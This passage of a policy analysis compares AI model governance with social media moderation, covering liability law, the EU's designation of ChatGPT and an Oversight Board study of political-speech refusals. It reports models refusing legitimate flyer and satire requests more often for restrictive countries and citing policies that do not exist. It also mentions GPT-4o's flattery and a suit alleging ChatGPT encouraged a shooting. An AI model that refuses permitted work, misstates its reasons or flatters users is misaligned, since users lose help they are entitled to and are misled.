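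AI developers also earn money from businesses that build on their models, and these businesses want to know in advance how a model will behave. According to Forum AI, Air Canada lost a tribunal case after arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A company in that position needs a model that follows its instructions and doesn't tell customers whatever they want to hear. Business customers may therefore put more pressure on AI developers to reduce flattery than advertisers, who benefit from engagement, ever put on Facebook to reduce angry posts.

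Income from businesses strengthens the prediction about detailed rules for outputs, because business customers benefit directly from such rules. If advertising is what makes companies secretive, subscriptions should weaken the predictions about secrecy, but so far they haven't. Anthropic has no ads in Claude, but, like OpenAI, it doesn't publish the weights of its reward signals. Two companies are a small sample, and companies that sell subscriptions also need users to keep coming back, but the similarity suggests that secrecy about training has causes other than advertising.

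### Private answers and the missing appeal

When Facebook removes a post, its author and readers can notice that it is gone. A chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, and Appel points out that the user may not realise the model has left anything out, because it still replies. According to Forum AI, safety teams at Meta could often spot misinformation by how fast and in what pattern people reshared it, almost without reading it, but people don't reshare private chats. Journalists and researchers lose the same evidence.

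The lack of an appeal is less serious for a single refusal because the user can rephrase the request or try another company's model within a minute, whereas someone whose post disappears from Facebook can't take their followers elsewhere.

It doesn't help people who never learn that an answer was slanted, or people whom an answer describes falsely to somebody else. One defamation claim over ChatGPT's output did reach a court, and OpenAI won. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take its output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce invented claims counted against a finding of negligence.

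The Oversight Board depends on appeals from people who know what Meta removed. AI models answer users in private, so few people know enough to appeal. This weakens the prediction that outside review of AI models would decide complaints one at a time, as it does for platforms.

### What outsiders can test

Nobody outside Meta can recreate a user's feed on demand, but anyone with access to an AI model can ask it the same question a hundred times. The Oversight Board used this access to test 10 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, and published the results in July as *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*

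The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that are more permissive (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place they picked four leaders or institutions and asked seven questions about each:

- Two questions asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical poem.
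- Three asked for a yes or no opinion, such as whether there were good reasons to protest against the leader.
- Two concerned violence against the leader or institution, such as a satirical poem depicting it.

They asked every question five times because a model's answers vary. This made 10 × 10 × 4 × 7 × 5 = 14,000 requests, of which 476 failed for technical reasons.

The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and poems about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The rates at which they refused to give an opinion didn't differ significantly. But when they gave one, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments and shouldn't protest against the restrictive ones.

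The models' explanations for refusing were often wrong. Some refusals cited a policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but the same models then wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board found no evidence that such policies existed. A model's explanation of a refusal therefore can't replace the notice that Meta sends when it removes a post. There is the same reason to doubt ChatGPT's explanations of how it used its memories of a user, which OpenAI's rules say it should give.

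The 20-point gap is large, but it doesn't show that a country's laws caused the refusals. The restrictive places are also more dangerous for protesters, so a model that took its user's safety into account would refuse more often there even if it had learned nothing from the law. The Oversight Board says it can't identify the cause, which could be the training data, later tuning, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these.

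The test had other limits. The researchers prompted the models only in English and connected from Australia, so they didn't learn what a user in Bangkok would see. They also used the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with the optional safety filters turned off, rather than through the chat apps most people use. Those apps add system prompts, memory and filters, which could raise or lower the refusal rate. Repeating the test more times would not have shown whether a government had asked for a restriction, how much users' ratings had counted in training, or how ads reach people.

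*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the Board's findings with a proposal the US Federal Trade Commission made in the same month. The Commission is concerned that AI companies might train models to "surreptitiously" distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert calls that premise speculative but says the problem the Board found is real. However, repeatedly questioning a model can reveal a distortion without showing whether anyone intended it, so a regulator concerned with intent would need the company's documents.

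The Board's test strongly supports the prediction that outside review would be limited to outputs. The Board has no authority over five of the six companies and didn't need it, because it examined only what any paying customer could get. It would need those companies' cooperation, or a law, to examine anything else.

### Liability for generated text

Section 230 protects Facebook from lawsuits over what its users write. It is much less clear that the law protects OpenAI, since no user wrote ChatGPT's answer. The statute covers information from "another information content provider", and Reason argues that a chatbot is itself the provider. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that the matter is hard to settle because the user started the exchange but didn't control the reply, the developer built the model but didn't write that particular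 reply, and the model isn't a legal person.

Whether Section 230 protects a platform can depend on who wrote the words. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two rulings on Meta from March 2026. In one case the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because its AI had allegedly helped write the ads. In the other the court accepted the defence because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms amplified the ads. Meta later won the first case anyway, when the court held that federal securities law ruled out the claims.

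The First Amendment may not provide the missing protection. In August 2026 a judge refused to block a California law limiting addictive feeds for minors, reasoning that the feeds reflect users' interests and don't express the platforms' views. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) suggests that features that generate new material could have neither protection. That is a law firm's prediction, and the ruling is under appeal.

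The best-known chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become addicted to a chatbot on Character.AI, died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Forum AI overstates the decision when it says she ruled that the output was a product and not protected speech.

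Goldman, a law professor, thinks even this went too far. He considers it obvious that words strung together are speech, and he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing the words it produces. He notes that the companies relied mainly on users' right to receive speech, which let them avoid saying whether they were the speakers. The case settled in early 2026, so no higher court has ruled on these questions.

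A lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct.

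A company that may be liable for what its model says has a strong reason to write rules for its output, which fits the prediction that such rules come first. Weaker immunity also supports the prediction that law will reveal more than voluntary documents do. Section 230 has often ended suits against platforms before the two sides exchanged evidence. If it doesn't cover chatbots, more cases should reach the stage where developers must hand over documents about training.

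### ChatGPT under European law, and duties to publish

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the tier's threshold.

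The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine may not cover ordinary conversations. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the law should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. Platform law shields companies from liability for what other people upload, so Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have wrongly implied that its answers came from somebody else.

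Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the Digital Services Act might still apply to ChatGPT's chat function, because OpenAI has to assess risks from systems related to its search engine. From January 2027, OpenAI must publish an ad repository, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks.

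If researchers use these duties to get data on how ChatGPT selects ads, that could disprove, at least in the EU, the prediction that outside review would be confined to outputs, and support the prediction about leaks and law. The platform record suggests caution, though. X's first fine under the same law was partly for hindering researchers, and an ad repository need not show bids or predicted clicks. It is also unclear whether researchers could demand information about training.

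California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, goes further than platform regulation did in one respect. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. It doesn't require a specification for a model's everyday behaviour, so OpenAI could withdraw the Model Spec without breaking the law.

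### Whether the comparison misleads

Someone who thinks a chatbot is a product rather than a host for other people's speech might reject the comparison altogether. Forum AI argues that social media companies spent fifteen years asking whether a post should stay up or come down, and that this was the wrong question. A model has no post to take down, so its developer has to ask what it should say. People who copy the platforms' remedies might set up appeals over single refusals when testing models before release and withdrawing bad ones would be more useful. The GPT-4o episode supports this view, since OpenAI corrected the flattery for everyone by withdrawing the update, which no appeals panel could have done case by case.

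Forum AI makes the same complaint about model specifications, saying they address whether something is permitted and not who might be affected. This describes usage policies better than it describes Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should consider whether a person would approve of their own reliance on it. Forum AI has a commercial interest in the view that developers' written rules aren't enough, because it evaluates models using standards that outside experts help define.

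Appel answers the general objection by arguing that, for regulation, social media and AI differ mostly in degree, not in kind. Both determine what content people see, learn from data, adapt to each user and make decisions opaquely. Some of the differences she listed in 2024 have narrowed now that ChatGPT carries ads. The Oversight Board also urges AI companies to learn from social media, although it has its own reasons to want a role in AI.

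The rulebooks could also be similar partly because staff moved from social media companies to AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* recounts that Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies, later headed trust and safety at OpenAI. If staff brought their ways of writing rules with them, the fact that both companies have long rules for outputs is weaker evidence that they faced the same pressures. Willner left OpenAI before it published the first Model Spec, so any influence he had on it was probably indirect.

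The objection weakens the comparison between content rules and specifications much more than the comparisons between a feed's ranking formula and a model's reward, or between Meta's ad auction and ChatGPT's. Facebook's weight for a comment and OpenAI's weight for a thumbs-up are both numbers that staff choose in private, and the fact that OpenAI's model writes the answers doesn't make its number any easier to see.
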